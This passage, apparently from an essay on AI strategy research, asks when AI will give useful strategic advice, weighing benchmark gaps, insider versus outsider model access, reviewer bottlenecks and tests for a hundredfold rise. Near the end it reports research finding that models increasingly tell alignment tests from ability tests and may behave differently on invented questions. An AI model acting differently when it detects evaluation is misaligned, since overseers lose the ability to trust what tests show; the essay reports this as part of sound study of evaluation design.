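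The gap exists because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer automatically, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. It is harder still to use for plans to prevent coups, because a year without a coup is weak evidence that a plan worked.

However, recent experience gives reason to doubt that the gap will last. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. AI solved one less than two years later. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He says he expected real insight to lag further behind the ability to solve hard problems with known answers. People who think AI will take decades to develop strategic judgement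 may be making the same mistake.

Even ordinary office work has turned out to be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that benchmarks imply with what OpenAI and Google see when their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark task lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both task lengths doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so the two aren't growing at the same rate.

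Another of METR's *Notes* gives one reason. METR's researchers asked software maintainers whether they would accept code changes to their projects that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half. If about half of the changes that pass automatic tests are still unacceptable to maintainers, a scoring guide for strategy reports could easily let through a larger share of unacceptable reports.

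Reliability is a separate problem, because small error rates add up in a long argument. If a report depends on 20 independent steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 54%.

The most encouraging evidence for strategy comes from forecasting, which is a large part of it. In February 2026 Forethought judged AI systems comparable to strong human forecasters. But Todd's results suggest that strong human forecasters are a low standard on questions about AI itself. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls an older version of the problem from the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and wondered what it meant to call them experts. An AI only as good as those analysts might agree with half of them and still be wrong.

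### Who gets to use it

AI strategy advice also has to reach the people who face the decisions, but AI companies have models that outsiders can't use. For example, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss includes an internal model, and Anthropic employees report a 12-fold speed-up from internal models.

How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsiders are. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a model three months behind the best can finish tasks a little over half as long as the best model can, and one six months behind can finish tasks about a third as long. A ministry that had to use either would be at a noticeable but not crippling disadvantage.

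That disadvantage grows if progress speeds up. If AI improved twice as fast as before, an outsider who is always six months behind would be as far behind in ability as someone a year behind was at the old pace. If it improved ten times as fast, six months would be like five years at the old pace. So the delay would do the most damage in an intelligence explosion, when people would most need advice.

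Companies could limit the damage by using their internal models for strategy research and publishing the results. They can move AI labour quickly, as OpenAI did when it put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem within days. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubts they will assign their AI labour to safety questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most AI researchers may work on the next generation of AI, or wherever else the returns are highest. Strategy research brings in little revenue, and accepting some of its conclusions, such as that a company should slow down, could be expensive.

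The cost of labour is probably a weaker obstacle. A company with 100,000 AI researchers that used even 1% of them for strategy would have the equivalent of 1,000 people working on it, about 20 times as many as today. If those AI researchers were good at strategy, a philanthropist could pay for the same number of copies of a public model without anyone's permission.

But outsiders can't buy a model that nobody sells, and they also lack much of the information a good strategist would want. METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic and still couldn't publish most of what convinced them. An AI adviser working for a parliament would have to rely on what METR published. Legislators would therefore know less about the pace of AI progress than the people they are supposed to restrain, and would have weaker AI to analyse it.

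This weakens the case for postponing questions about how to oversee AI companies, because outsiders can expect AI help with those questions later than insiders and cannot count on insiders to share it. It weakens the case much less for questions like how to divide galaxies.

### More output and better decisions

Software best shows what happens after AI multiplies output, because people measure almost everything about it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

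Suppose the true figure is exactly two. If productivity always grew as a fixed power of the amount of code, that power would be

ln 2 / ln 8 ≈ 0.33

or a cube root. A hundredfold increase in code would then make researchers less than five times as productive. The real gain could be larger, since two is only Kwa's lower limit, so this is a way to picture the problem, not a forecast.

The gap exists because writing code was only one of the things that limited programmers. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. Strategy research has more of these steps, and people do almost all of them. Before a report on coups makes a difference, an official has to read it, believe it and win an argument with colleagues, and a legislature may have to vote. AI can shorten the reading, but it can't make a committee meet sooner.

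A single strategy report can be very valuable if it reaches the right person before an important decision, whereas an app needs many users before it does much good. A modest rise in good reports could therefore be enough where a few people decide, such as when a company's board considers handing strategic choices to AI. It would help less where thousands of people have to change what they do.

It is also much harder to tell whether AI advice is improving decisions than whether it is improving software. Good decisions can't be counted like app downloads, and a minister who follows bad advice may still get a good result by luck. One possible test is to give officials realistic cases from the past, provide AI advice to a randomly chosen half of the officials, and compare how well the two groups notice the warning signs. The cases would have to be unfamiliar to both the officials and the AI.

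More output can even make decisions worse. Suppose a minister has time to read ten reports and used to receive ten, six of them good. With AI, she now receives 1,000, of which 200 are good. If she picks ten at random, she will read on average only two good reports instead of six.

### What the five positions predict

Each position makes some predictions that people can check before 2031.

| Position | What its supporters should expect | What should change their minds |
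| --- | --- | --- |
| Postpone whatever can wait | Models produce strategy work that experts use, and outsiders can run them, well before the later decisions | Judgement stays at "borderline" for years, or the best models stay inside companies |
| Apply only a discount | Help arrives in time for some topics and not for others | Help arrives in time for nearly everything, or for nearly nothing |
| Prepare for the decisions that come first | Dangerous uses of AI and lasting precedents come before good advice | Several governments have good AI advisers before anyone could carry out a coup with AI |
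| Lay foundations | AI systems do clearly better strategy work when they start from human frameworks | They do equally well without them |
| Prepare the handover | Training data, tests and practice noticeably improve AI strategy work | Ordinary commercial development produces good strategists anyway |

People could test the fourth prediction now by giving two groups of AI agents the same question, but giving only one group a good human paper on the subject. Experts would then compare the results without knowing which group produced them. If the paper makes no difference to agents that are already competent, foundational work looks less valuable. The same design would work for the fifth prediction, comparing agents with and without extra training on strategy examples.

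The predictions can also come true together. A small group might take control from one government, and then, by 2029, AI might do excellent strategy work, but with models that only two companies can use. Supporters of postponing would have correctly predicted the amount and kind of AI labour but misjudged which work could safely wait.

### How to recognise a hundredfold rise

People will disagree about whether the early period has ended unless they say beforehand how to measure it. The number of AI-written reports is a poor measure, because it could rise a hundredfold overnight without anyone learning anything.

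A better measure would count only answers as good as the ones people produce today. Suppose a typical strategy question takes one researcher three months. A team of five then answers about 1.67 questions a month without AI, so a hundredfold rise would mean about 167 a month. Judges who don't know which answers had AI help would have to rate the AI-assisted answers as highly as those people produced alone.

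The time people spend judging the answers also counts. Five people have about 800 working hours a month. If they need an hour to judge each AI draft, they can judge 800 drafts, and at least 21% must be good for the team to reach 167 answers. If only 10% are good, the team gets only 80 answers, or about 48 times its old output, even if the drafts are free. A full eight-hour day per draft is more realistic for a serious report, and at that rate the team can judge only 100 drafts. It then can't reach 167 even if every draft is excellent, unless AI takes over the judging too.

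So a true hundredfold rise probably requires people to trust AI systems to judge one another's strategy work, or to accept reports that nobody has read carefully. Vaintrob and colleagues' early period may therefore last longer than forecasts of AI ability suggest. AI could also produce better answers than any human team could, which this test would miss. Judges could account for that by estimating how many ordinary answers they would trade for one of these, though their estimates may differ.

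In METR's test-design task, the researchers who would use the designs also score them. A similar exercise for strategy could begin with a few dozen unpublished questions. If experts accept one AI answer in 50 this year and one in five next year, that would be much better evidence about when AI can help with strategy than another fall in pretraining loss.

The questions should come from real work. In another of METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because the setting looks fake. A model might also behave differently on an invented question about coups than on a real one from a ministry.

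Testers would need to run the exercise separately with the companies' internal models, public models and models anyone can download. They should also follow some of the accepted answers for a year and record whether anybody used them to make a decision. If capacity has risen a hundredfold at one company but only fivefold for a parliament, only the company's strategists have reached the end of the early period.
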